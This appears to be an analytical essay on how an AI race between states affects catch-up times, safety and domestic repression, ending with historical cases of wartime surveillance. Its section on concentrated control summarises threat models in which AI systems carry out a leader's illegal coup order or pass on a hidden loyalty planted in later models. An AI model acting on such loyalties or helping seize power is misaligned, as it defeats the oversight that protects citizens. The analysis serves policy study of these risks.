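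Limits on chips mainly reduce the trailing state's own research speed (a), and safeguards against distillation, theft and leaks reduce diffusion (δ). If catching up would take 12 months from a six-month lag, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. In Gan's simulations of larger cuts, reducing research speed by a quarter raised the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion raised it to 14.9.

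Halving δ, the main source of Belmar's progress, adds only three months to its catch-up time because in this simulation Arden makes the cut on the same day it halts, so the gap has had no time to widen. If Arden instead halves δ and continues at full speed, Belmar can no longer keep pace, and the gap grows from 12 points towards 24, reaching 18 after about 11 months. If Arden halted once the gap had reached 24, Belmar would need 22 months to catch up, compared with less than 15 if the gap were still 12. A state that wants the option of pausing safely therefore gains much more by restricting diffusion well before the pause than by doing so when the pause begins.

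The model's weakest assumption is that δ is stable, because not every channel of diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap. Stolen weights can close the whole gap in a day. A published method may take about as long to use whether the reader is three months behind or nine. Distillation may stop helping before the student matches the teacher, which would make the last part of the catch-up slower than the formula implies.

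A halt could also change δ. Diffusion would speed up because distillers would have longer to work on the same model, and engineers at idle laboratories might speed it up further by leaving for jobs abroad. But a government strict enough to stop its own companies might also restrict foreign access to their models. Gan concedes that the decision to publish capabilities affects diffusion and that a pause could change how much countries invest in compute. The model includes neither effect.

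### When AI speeds up AI research

All these estimates become less certain if AI takes over most AI research and makes it much faster. Suppose Arden's research accelerates from 2 points a month to 20. Belmar's position then depends mostly on whether diffusion accelerates too.

| What speeds up tenfold | Eventual gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if Arden then halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 points | 6 months | 11 months |
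| Arden's progress only | 156 points | 7.8 months | 30 months |
| Arden's progress and diffusion | 16 points | 24 days | 3 months |
| Arden's progress, diffusion and Belmar's own research | 12 points | 18 days | 1 month |

If only Arden speeds up, Belmar's lag barely changes, but the gap becomes 13 times as large and Belmar would need two and a half years to close it. An analyst who tracked only the lag would report that little had happened. On Gan's scale, the same lag can also correspond to very different gaps. A leader at full speed is at about 0.29 six months before it reaches 1, so a rival six months behind would be 0.71 short of the leader when the leader reaches 1, compared with 0.06 at the start.

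In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether such a lead could let one country produce nearly all of the world's output. He argues that once AI and robots can do all work, output can be used to build more of them, which produce more output, so larger economies grow faster and pull away. But other countries could combine their economies through trade, so he thinks a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. He considers this plausible for the United States after it develops AGI, or for the United States and its allies.

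The objection he takes most seriously is diffusion, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Foreign buyers can take apart a robot or distil any model they pay to use. American companies would also compete to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In his example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build better robots in German factories, and those robots then build the next generation there.

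Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He says he is least sure about this part of his article.

The argument against him is that people copy at human speed. If AI made American research 100 times faster, it would progress as much in six months as it used to in 50 years. If German engineers took three months to understand a new machine, it would be long obsolete by the time they could build it. Leaks might also become rarer, since a laboratory staffed by AI systems has few employees for spies to recruit or rivals to hire.

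Whether this is right depends largely on how good the copiers' AI is. If German engineers can use AI about as good as the Americans', there is no obvious reason why copying would speed up less than invention, since a copier starts with more clues. If their AI is six months behind at a time of explosive progress, it might be far too weak to help. The outcome could therefore depend on whom American companies are willing to sell their AI to. Several competing companies would probably sell good models to German manufacturers, but a single company with government backing might refuse to help anyone copy its products.

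The record so far is slightly more favourable to Davidson. The best American score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 14 points a year since. If Chinese research and diffusion had stayed the same, that acceleration should have lengthened China's lag. The lag has instead shrunk since its 2024 peak, so Chinese research, diffusion or both must have improved. But American progress sped up by about half, during years when people still did most of the research, and this may be weak evidence about what would happen if it sped up ten or a hundred times.

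Even a very large gap might not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly for a state to mass-produce them quickly. They also argue that a state about to fall hopelessly behind would have a strong incentive to sabotage the leader's data centres or even attack them with missiles. And if AI capability grew explosively, the most powerful systems could end up under nobody's control, so no state would have the advantage. They don't present any of these points as conclusive, and the argument about weapons would be weaker if AI soon learned to design and run factories.

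Their argument most relevant to catch-up times is that a trailing state with enough chips and skill could erase a lead of any size through theft, as long as AI companies' security remains too weak. On a common five-level scale of computer security, only the top level would keep out a determined major power, and AI companies were generally at level two or three in July 2025.

The AI Futures Project concludes from this that slowing down to improve security could give the United States a larger lead when superhuman AI arrives. If the United States raced ahead with weak security, China might have the same AI almost immediately.

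## Why competition might turn AI on a state's own population, and why it might not

A government that expects a rival to catch up within a year has an obvious reason to buy chips and guard its models, but no obvious reason to search its own citizens' messages. Five main arguments connect competition to domestic use of AI. A government can use its rival to justify exceptional powers, or decide that complying with legal limits takes too long. It can use police contracts to build up its AI industry. A race can leave the best AI in very few hands, and agencies can turn tools they bought for use abroad on people at home. Each of these arguments could fail at some step, and competition also gives governments reasons to treat their people better.

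### A foreign threat as a reason for new powers

The oldest of these arguments predates AI. A government warns of a foreign threat and asks for powers it would not normally get. Legislators and judges object less than usual, and the government keeps the powers after the danger has passed.

AI lets a government do more with its legal powers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that governments often don't fully use the powers they have because they lack staff. Suppose a law lets the police review the messages of anyone in contact with a hostile state. If 200 analysts each checked five people a week, they would get through about 50,000 people a year. Software could check everyone the law covers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and adds that authoritarian practices are not confined to authoritarian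 governments.

Forethought expects less scrutiny of AI in a crisis. The threat of war could push armies to deploy AI hastily, and a pandemic or political unrest could lead a head of state to deploy it under emergency powers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of state creates the crisis by launching a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that people blame on a foreign power.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that an AI race will frighten people enough. News that Chinese models are four months behind American ones doesn't give people a reason to fear for their immediate safety. To frighten them enough, a government would probably need a danger inside the country, such as spies, sabotage or foreign propaganda. Competition in AI can produce all three, but the natural response to spies in AI laboratories is to vet a few thousand employees, which is much narrower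 than watching the whole population.

### Rules that take too long

A warrant can take days and an audit can take months, so officials who think they are in a race may decide they don't have time for either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a reluctance to accept strict limits at home unless adversaries make comparable commitments, but its examples are about rules on companies.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical version of this argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

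Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Arden has a capability of 0.9 and Belmar 0.6, that enmity is 0.6, and that both sides know these values. If Arden chose full safety, its score would be −0.1, and Belmar could win with a safety level just under 0.7. It would do so, because a nearly 70 percent chance of success is worth nearly 0.7 to it, while a safe victory for Arden is worth only 0.4.

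Arden therefore lowers its safety to 0.5, the level at which Belmar no longer gains by undercutting it. To win, Belmar would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to Belmar. Letting Arden win is worth the same, because it gives a 50 percent chance of an outcome that Belmar values at 0.4. Arden wins the race, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

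| Leader's advantage in capability | Enmity of 0.3 | Enmity of 0.6 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67 percent | 83 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 40 percent |

A government that sees the race as all or nothing belongs in the right-hand column. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

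Knowing more about each other can make the teams more reckless. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, so the state with the higher score usually, but not always, wins. They find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small advantage almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, secrecy is worse, because a state that doesn't know it is hopelessly behind may needlessly cut corners on safety. They cite the missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet boasts helped convince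 the United States that it was behind. The United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The example fits only loosely, since building many missiles is different from skipping safety tests.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how a trailing state's behaviour depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind it is. A trailing state with little chance of winning, or only moderate hostility to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. If hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it uses the technology while still behind. The shared risk then falls if it draws level, so a close race is not always the most dangerous kind.

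All three models are about accidents, and none includes citizens, courts or police, so applying them to civil liberties is an analogy. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to domestic politics. They find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against accidents when its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy, but this finding rests on their assumption that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do.

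The analogy may understate the danger in one way. In the models, a disaster ruins the prize for everybody, so even a reckless team has some reason to be careful. By contrast, a government that abolishes warrants mostly harms other people, and it may welcome the extra power.

The analogy also assumes that breaking the rule makes the state faster. Skipping safety tests gets a model out sooner, but requiring police to get a warrant for a face search doesn't delay a model's training. Only some limits on the state could slow it down in a race, such as privacy rules that keep phone or health records out of training data. The argument applies to the other limits only if politicians treat all rules on AI as obstacles, even those that don't slow anything down.

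### Police contracts that help the AI industry

Governments could also come to see surveillance as a way to compete. When police hire an AI company to identify people on street cameras, the company gets money, a chance to test its software on a whole city, and footage that no private customer could supply. It uses these to improve products that it also sells to shops, banks and foreign buyers. Officials who care only about the country's position in AI then have a reason to support surveillance, alongside those who want it for control. Economists who study Chinese police contracts have developed this argument in the most detail.

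A strong rival makes the growth of AI companies more valuable to a government, so it might now see a contract that once looked wasteful as industrial policy. Competition can therefore explain why a government buys a lot of AI, but not why it buys it for the police, since a large hospital system could also give AI companies money, data and a place to test their products.

The data may also be the wrong kind. Street footage helps with recognising faces, but the tests on which the United States leads China mostly measure reasoning, programming and mathematics. A country could become the world leader in surveillance software and still gain very little on the frontier. Companies known for surveillance might also lose foreign customers, which would reduce the benefit to the state that hired them.

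### Fewer people in control of the best AI

A government that fears losing the AI race may put its best AI into a single national project, which is easier to protect from spies and can combine the country's compute. Forethought worries that this would give a few people enough power that no one else in the country could resist them. Its April 2025 report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which was far beyond the systems available at the time.

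A coup today needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep working. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely face an attempt. Their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could remove this protection.

The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person. In one scenario, tensions with a rival rise and the army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but don't make clear which comes first when the two conflict. He later gives an illegal order that helps him seize power, and the robots carry it out. He wouldn't need to control the whole army this way, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those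 battalions could stop other forces from intervening.

The head of an AI company might also have its AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones, including those the army eventually used. Finally, a small group might have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover, hack military systems or win elections with propaganda that opponents couldn't match.

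A seizure of power is closely connected to domestic deployment, though the two are distinct. Forethought expects that, even without robot soldiers, loyal AI in government offices could make it much easier to watch people, censor them and target political opponents.

In this argument, competition pushes armies to automate quickly and gives governments a reason to centralise AI development. But Forethought also names two other causes of concentration. Training costs are rising, and the first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead. Both could happen without a foreign rival, so an American company's dominance of the industry would not by itself show that competition with China was responsible.

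Forethought accepts that centralisation could also reduce racing between developers, leave more money for safety and make models harder to steal. It still recommends avoiding centralisation unless other risks require it, and wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by extending the main argument for racing. Supporters of an American race to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) say it would give its owner a decisive military advantage over other states. Katzke and Futerman reply that it would also give the company, project leader or security officials in control of it a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States.

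Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours racing, hopes the American constitutional tradition will prevent abuse. Katzke and Futerman think that making superintelligence answerable to courts and voters would take time and openness, but they expect a racing project to work quickly, in secret and without public input. They also doubt that any design could make such a powerful system compatible with democracy.

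They conclude too quickly that power abroad would bring power at home. The American armed forces already have far more firepower than any domestic opponent, but a president who wanted to use them for a coup would need thousands of people to obey. Superintelligence would change this only if it made those people unnecessary and very few people controlled it. Requiring several officials to approve each major order would make a coup harder, provided that nobody could hack the system or replace the officials.

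The conclusion also depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, which James Fearon doubts, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. If they are right, states have less to fear from the winners of a race and less reason to race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that whoever controlled superintelligence could stage a "snap coup", so a state that won the race might then become unstable internally.

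### Foreign tools turned on people at home

An intelligence agency needs software, trained staff and a supplier to sort through a foreign army's phone calls. Once it has them, sorting domestic calls costs little extra. Similarly, the police can take over a border ministry's face-matching system.

General-purpose AI is easier for a state to turn on its own population than most older military technology was. A submarine is no use for controlling a city, but a model that writes persuasive propaganda in a foreign language can probably also write it in the government's own language. An autonomous drone built for use abroad can also attack people at home.

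Forethought tentatively suggests a strict rule against AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Under this rule, the army could use fully autonomous weapons abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could respond to a human uprising. Forethought warns that the rule could have dangerous edge cases. For example, a government might claim that protesters were working for an invader.

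This argument holds only if a tool built for use abroad is also useful at home, and often it won't be. Police who can order a phone company to hand over its records don't need software for breaking into foreign networks. Many democracies also have laws that keep foreign intelligence services out of domestic policing. A government would have to change or ignore those laws, and the agencies might resist sharing their tools and budgets.

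### Why a competing state might hold back

Competition makes some people more valuable to their government, starting with AI researchers. Katzke and Futerman note that intense surveillance inside a national AI project could deter the best candidates. Some might go to a rival. Soldiers, engineers and taxpayers also matter more to a government that expects a long contest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. They argue that this would stop being true if AI could do the supporters' work and followed the dictator's orders. Forethought makes the same argument and adds that AI could make a government less financially dependent on its people. Governments funded by oil revenue often become less accountable because they don't need to tax their citizens, and revenue from taxing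 AI companies could have a similar effect.

How soon this could happen depends on the job. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but they can't replace workers at any price until they can do the work. A government might be able to replace the analysts who read intercepted messages long before it could replace its soldiers or electricians. It could then carry out surveillance without some of the most important witnesses, the employees who might refuse to take part or tell a journalist, while still depending on people for other work.

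AI workers might also refuse. Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. This training would protect people from surveillance only where the law forbids it, because a model that follows the law will carry out a legal search of everybody's messages.

Reputation gives governments another reason for restraint. A state that asks allies to trust its AI because its people are free could lose their trust if it copies its rival's methods. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States remains a liberal democracy. But concern for reputation only discourages practices that outsiders can see, so it might push a government towards secret programmes. It also does little to restrain a government that presents surveillance as an achievement, as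 one might in a country with low crime and orderly streets.

Heavy surveillance could also make AI less useful to the economy. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain power from using a technology widely, a government in a race should want hospitals, firms and ordinary people to trust AI with their data. People who think the police can read what they tell a chatbot will tell it less. This could help explain the pattern the Carnegie Endowment describes in China, where the government turns to growth when it feels technologically vulnerable. A state might still avoid the trade-off by putting cameras in the streets but not monitoring business software. Surveillance also may not deter people from using AI, since many keep using phones they know the police can trace.

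Rulers also have a selfish reason for caution, because someone could use AI to seize power from them. Katzke and Futerman include this danger in their case for mutual restraint, alongside war and loss of control over AI. In their illustration, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both refrain from building superintelligence and 1 if both race to build it. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing the same as the other.

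With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. The payoffs are only illustrative, and a leader who expects to control the AI personally might value winning at far more than 2. Restraint in this game means not building superintelligence, so a government could honour an agreement to hold back and still use weaker AI on its own people.

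### Whether a longer lead makes people safer

A short lead makes it easier to claim there is no time for courts or public debate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, until it takes all of them. If civil liberties work the same way, people in the leading state should be safer when its rival is further behind.

But a rival also limits what the leader can do. Researchers who dislike how their government uses AI can look for work in the rival country, and allies can buy the rival's products. If the leader were far enough ahead, neither alternative would be worth much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a decisive advantage could replace the present system, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy led by one state. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country or company could turn a temporary lead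 into permanent dominance. If a small group seized power in a dominant country, foreign governments might be unable to put pressure on it.

The danger of a coup depends mainly on how far one project is ahead of other developers at home, while the pressure to hurry depends mainly on how far the country is ahead of its rival.

| | Foreign rival close behind | Foreign rival far behind |
|---|---|---|
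| Several strong developers at home | Pressure to hurry, but others at home can check the leading project | Little pressure to hurry, and others at home can check the leading project |
| One dominant project at home | Pressure to hurry, and few people able to check the project | Little pressure to hurry, but few checks at home or abroad |

The United States in 2026 is closest to the top left, with a lead of months over China and several companies near the frontier. If it merged those companies' work into a national project to stay ahead, it would move to the bottom left, where a government has a reason to hurry and a dominant project. It might later reach the bottom right if the project succeeded. Forethought thinks a serious risk of a coup would remain even in the top row, where several companies are at a similar level.

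Very fast progress could also leave a state feeling pressure to hurry even when it has a large lead. When only Arden's research sped up tenfold, Belmar ended up less than eight months behind on the calendar, because the much larger gap gave it more to copy. But if Arden had then stopped, Belmar would have needed two and a half years to catch up. A government that measured its lead in calendar time would feel rushed while its leading project gained abilities that no other developer, court or legislature could match.

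Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a longer lead would make domestic deployment more or less likely. That depends on how much governments respond to urgency and how much outside pressure restrains them, and nobody has measured either for AI.

### What each argument predicts

These arguments predict different things that researchers could look for in laws, contracts and official records.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
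|---|---|---|
| A foreign threat justifies new powers | Powers expand after foreign threats rise, even when the country is calm, and remain afterwards | Powers expand after protests or crime, whatever the rival does |
| Rules on the state cost speed | Governments drop the limits that delay AI development first | Governments drop limits on police that delay nothing, or drop none |
| Police contracts help the industry | Police buy AI even in quiet cities, and their suppliers improve faster at other products | Purchases follow unrest, and suppliers gain only in surveillance |
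| Racing concentrates control | As the race tightens, fewer people have access to the best models and the army automates faster | Access stays broad and several suppliers remain |
| Agencies turn foreign tools inward | The same software, staff or suppliers appear abroad first and at home later | Domestic agencies buy different tools from different suppliers |
| The state needs its people | Controls on researchers and soldiers loosen as the race tightens, except where AI can replace them | Controls tighten on the people the state needs most |
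| The state wants to look better | Abuses that foreigners can see decline, especially while the state is competing for allies | Publicity abroad makes no difference |
| Surveillance hurts trust and innovation | Controls on businesses and AI users loosen when the state is falling behind | Controls tighten even where they clearly reduce the use of AI |

If surveillance increases during a race, several of these arguments could explain it, but so could a government's desire for more control that has nothing to do with the race. The timing and details of specific purchases are better evidence of motive. If a ministry buys cameras for a quiet city from a company that the government is promoting abroad, industrial policy is a plausible motive. If it buys them a month after a riot, fear of unrest is more likely, even if the minister cites competition with China.

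The argument about coups is the hardest to test before it is too late, because the clearest evidence would be a coup. Researchers can watch for the conditions that Forethought describes, such as a single national project, officials with exclusive access to its best models, or military AI that takes orders from one person. None of these would prove that anyone planned to seize power, and a government could have good reasons for some of them.

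## What past wars and rivalries did to repression at home

Political scientists have studied how past wars and rivalries relate to repression across most of the world's countries. The most recent studies find somewhat more repression where a government faces a foreign threat. These studies mostly count killings, torture and political imprisonment, and few cover surveillance or censorship.

### What the cross-national studies found

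*Repression of Human Rights to Personal Integrity in the 1980s* (Poe and Tate, 1994) compared 153 countries, rating each government on how widely it imprisoned, tortured or killed people for political reasons. The regression included each country's rating from the previous year, so a long-standing police state did not count as new evidence every year. Abuse was substantially higher in countries taking part in a civil or international war, and substantially lower in democracies. A country's wealth and population mattered less.

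*Human Rights Violations, Umbrella Concepts, and Empirical Analysis* (McCormick and Mitchell 1997) doubts part of this result because the measures of civil war and repression overlap. A government that kills many people while fighting rebels adds to the death count that defines a civil war and also gets a worse rating for repression. This criticism applies much less to wars between states, which are closer to an AI race. The paper also objects to putting imprisonment and torture on one scale, because a government can do a lot of one and little of the other. That distinction would matter for AI too, since face recognition is more useful for finding people to imprison than for torture.

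Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones tested how well the supposed causes of repression predict it in *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2014). They trained a machine learning model on possible causes, then shuffled the values of one cause at a time to see whether the predictions got worse. Many causes that scholars considered important did not help the model predict repression, while democracy and civil war clearly did.

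Enterline and Gleditsch (1999), in *Threats, opportunity, and force*, used data from 1948 to 1982 to study how leaders respond to trouble at home. Leaders repressed more when they faced domestic threats, but their decisions to repress were independent of their decisions to enter foreign conflicts, according to Hummel's *Repression and International Conflict* (2014). This supports the view that governments repress mainly because of unrest, but it is weaker evidence about what they do when a rival gets stronger and nobody is protesting.

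Since AI competition has so far involved no fighting between the leading states, studies of wars could miss its effects. In *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry*, Bak, Chávez and Rider (2020) studied strategic rivalries, in which states regard each other as lasting threats even in peacetime. They found that states in such rivalries had more domestic unrest and relied more on repression. Of the situations these studies cover, strategic rivalry is the most like the present relationship between the United States and China. But if rivalry leads to repression by causing unrest, a country that stays calm might see little change in repression.

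The most detailed estimate is in Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, which covers countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, from 1980 to 2016. Their index of external threat combines six signs of danger:

- a rivalry with another state
- a territorial claim against the country
- a position between two rivals
- the number of borders
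- military spending by neighbours that are not allies
- the time since another state last targeted the country

They compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything permanent, such as its culture or geography.

Some researchers expected foreign threats to both increase and reduce repression. Threats would make citizens more willing to let leaders crack down on suspected enemy sympathisers. They would also push governments to raise taxes and build better administrations, which could then pay, train and discipline their police. Ukraine did some of both after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. It introduced a war tax, reformed its civil service and later charged a leading pro-Russian politician with treason.

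In the main estimate, one extra point of threat directly adds 0.311 points of repression. It also adds 0.147 points of state capacity, and each point of capacity removes 0.134 points of repression. The added capacity therefore removes about 0.02 points of repression, only around 6 percent of the direct effect. A one-standard-deviation rise in threat increases repression by 0.14 standard deviations. If countries' repression scores followed a bell curve, that would move a country in the middle of the ranking past about 6 percent of the others.

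The sample leaves out the United States and most other rich democracies. Some evidence suggests that foreign threats increase repression most in the sample's most autocratic and most democratic countries, but Artabe and colleagues call it inconclusive. If the pattern held up, democracy would lower the general level of repression without making a country less sensitive to foreign threats.

Gibler (2010), in *Outside-In*, argues that a serious threat leads opposition parties to support the leader, who then weakens institutions that could block him. Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, use a similar argument to explain why some democracies collapse. Much of the public may also go along with the leader. Gibler and Miller (2014), in *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war*, argue that people who want security usually provide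 the resources for larger armies willingly.

This research is mainly about threats to territory. People who fear that a foreign army will occupy their town have a much stronger reason to accept emergency rule than people whose country is behind in AI. Countries with disputed borders also differ from safer ones in many other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the dispute.

Leaders also have some freedom to decide what counts as a threat. *Licensing Repression* (Davenport 2007) argues that governments "license" repression by naming a danger, which lets them use coercion without the usual political consequences. They may do this before any dissent has occurred, as American governments did with communists from the 1930s to the 1960s. An index built from borders and military budgets would miss a threat that a government had exaggerated or invented.

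### Repressive governments may also start more conflicts

Foreign threats and repression would be correlated even if threats never caused repression, as long as repressive governments made more enemies. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are repressive, and that half of those have a hostile rival because their governments provoke other countries. Of the other 80 countries, only 16 have a rival. Although rivalry caused none of the repression in this example, 10 of the 26 countries with rivals are repressive (38 percent), compared with 10 of the 74 without rivals (14 percent).

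A good deal of evidence supports this reverse effect. Burke-White (2004) found that since 1990, states that systematically abused their own citizens were also the most likely to commit aggression abroad. Duck of Minerva's *The Constructivist Peace* describes a study by Mary Caprioli and Peter Trumbore in which a country's human rights record predicted violence between states even after accounting for its type of government.

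Hummel's master's report, which uses data from 1976 to 2004, found that repressive states were more likely to start a conflict the following year. Extremely repressive states were almost never targets. Hummel's explanation is that mass repression shows foreign governments that a regime is willing and preparing to use force.

These findings suggest that the estimate by Artabe and colleagues could be biased in either direction. Artabe and colleagues assume that threats mostly originate outside the threatened country, but a belligerent government helps create the rivalries in their index. On the other hand, if extreme repression deters attackers, very repressive countries will go longer without being targeted and will look safer as a result.

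Checking whether war or repression came first doesn't fully show which caused the other, because governments prepare for wars they expect. For example, the United States arrested members of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, while it was preparing for the First World War and during the war itself. The arrests made it harder for the union to organise general strikes.

Sudden attacks are more informative. The US government did not choose when Japan would bomb Pearl Harbor or when al-Qaeda would strike New York, so it is easier to tell what changed because of the attacks. Single cases can also show how officials used a particular technology, which no index of repression records.

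### Census cards and Japanese Americans

Artabe and colleagues note that American officials had begun planning camps for Japanese Americans by 1936, five years before Pearl Harbor. But they lacked a quick way to find everyone. The Census Bureau had put the answers from its 1940 census on punched cards, which machines could sort by race and place. Within weeks of the attack in December 1941, the bureau was producing counts of Japanese Americans for the army, in some cities block by block. The army used these counts to plan the removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast, roughly two thirds of them American citizens.

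These counts contained no names. But in March 1942, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the bureau share individual answers with other agencies for war purposes. In August 1943, the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer discovered this in 2007.

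The government justified the removal of Japanese Americans as a defence against spying and sabotage. A federal commission later found no documented case of either by a Japanese American on the West Coast, and blamed the removals on racial prejudice, war hysteria and poor political leadership. Census data had sped up the removals but had not made the country safer. The power to share census answers lapsed in 1947. In 1988 Congress apologised and awarded each surviving internee $20,000.

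The census would also have helped the government find German and Italian immigrants, but the government did not remove those communities en masse. It did not remove most Japanese Americans in Hawaii either, although the attack had taken place there. They made up more than a third of the islands' population, and the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of roughly 158,000, partly because the local economy could not run without them. This supports the argument that governments restrain themselves when they need people's work. The restraint was limited, because Hawaii was under martial law and the army made residents of every background register and be fingerprinted.

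### Telegrams and covert campaigns

As the Second World War ended in August 1945, army intelligence asked three American telegraph companies to let it keep copying international telegrams so it could read foreign governments' messages. The National Security Agency (NSA) later took over the programme, called SHAMROCK. In the 1960s the companies began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search them by computer for any name. Other agencies sent it the names of Americans, including civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War.

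In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated this and other secret programmes. It found that the NSA's watch lists had included about 1,650 American names between 1967 and 1973, and that analysts eventually received about 150,000 telegrams a month through SHAMROCK. This is the clearest American example of a foreign intelligence tool turned inward, because the suppliers and the data stayed the same and the NSA only had to change its search terms.

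The Church Committee also examined COINTELPRO, a series of covert operations that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began against the Communist Party in 1956. The FBI justified the operations by the party's links to Moscow, though the party was already shrinking quickly. The FBI was also frustrated that the Supreme Court had made communists harder to prosecute. COINTELPRO later spread to civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and student radicals. FBI agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired, and one letter appeared to urge Martin Luther King to kill himself.

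From 1967 to 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency ran a programme called CHAOS that looked for foreign control of the antiwar movement. The agency's analysts repeatedly told the White House that they had found no significant evidence of it, but this apparently led officials to ask for a wider search. A government that wants to find foreign control of domestic protest may react the same way when an AI search finds none, and an AI search would be much less expensive to repeat.

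COINTELPRO ended in 1971 after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers. SHAMROCK ended in 1975, while Congress was investigating it. In 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act created a special court and required agencies to get its approval for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

### Phone records after 2001

Within a month of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said. Officials argued that the records could reveal contacts between foreign terrorists and people in the United States. From 2006, the court approved the collection in secret.

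An analyst would start with a suspicious phone number and could look at everyone within three steps of it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, calculated that if each person had 75 contacts, one number would lead to 75 people at the first step, 5,625 at the second and more than 420,000 at the third. In 2012, the NSA began such searches from fewer than 300 numbers.

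The board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The programme's best result was to draw attention to a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without it.

The former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked proof of the programme in June 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it, and the USA Freedom Act then ended bulk collection by the NSA. Under a narrower replacement, the phone companies kept the records. The NSA later abandoned the replacement, and the legal basis for it expired in 2020.

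### Harm from the nuclear race

The nuclear race is the closest precedent for a race over a technology, and most of the harm it did to Americans had nothing to do with controlling them. On 2 December 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three months earlier, long before American intelligence expected it. The Air Force wanted to learn to detect plutonium plants from a distance, so that it could estimate how much plutonium the Soviets were making and how fast they were progressing.

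Workers normally let used reactor fuel cool for about 90 days before processing it, because half of its radioactive iodine decays every eight days. For this experiment, called the Green Run because the fuel was "green", or fresh, they waited only 16 days, so the fuel contained roughly 600 times as much of this iodine as usual. The weather then kept the cloud close to the ground, and nobody warned the people living nearby.

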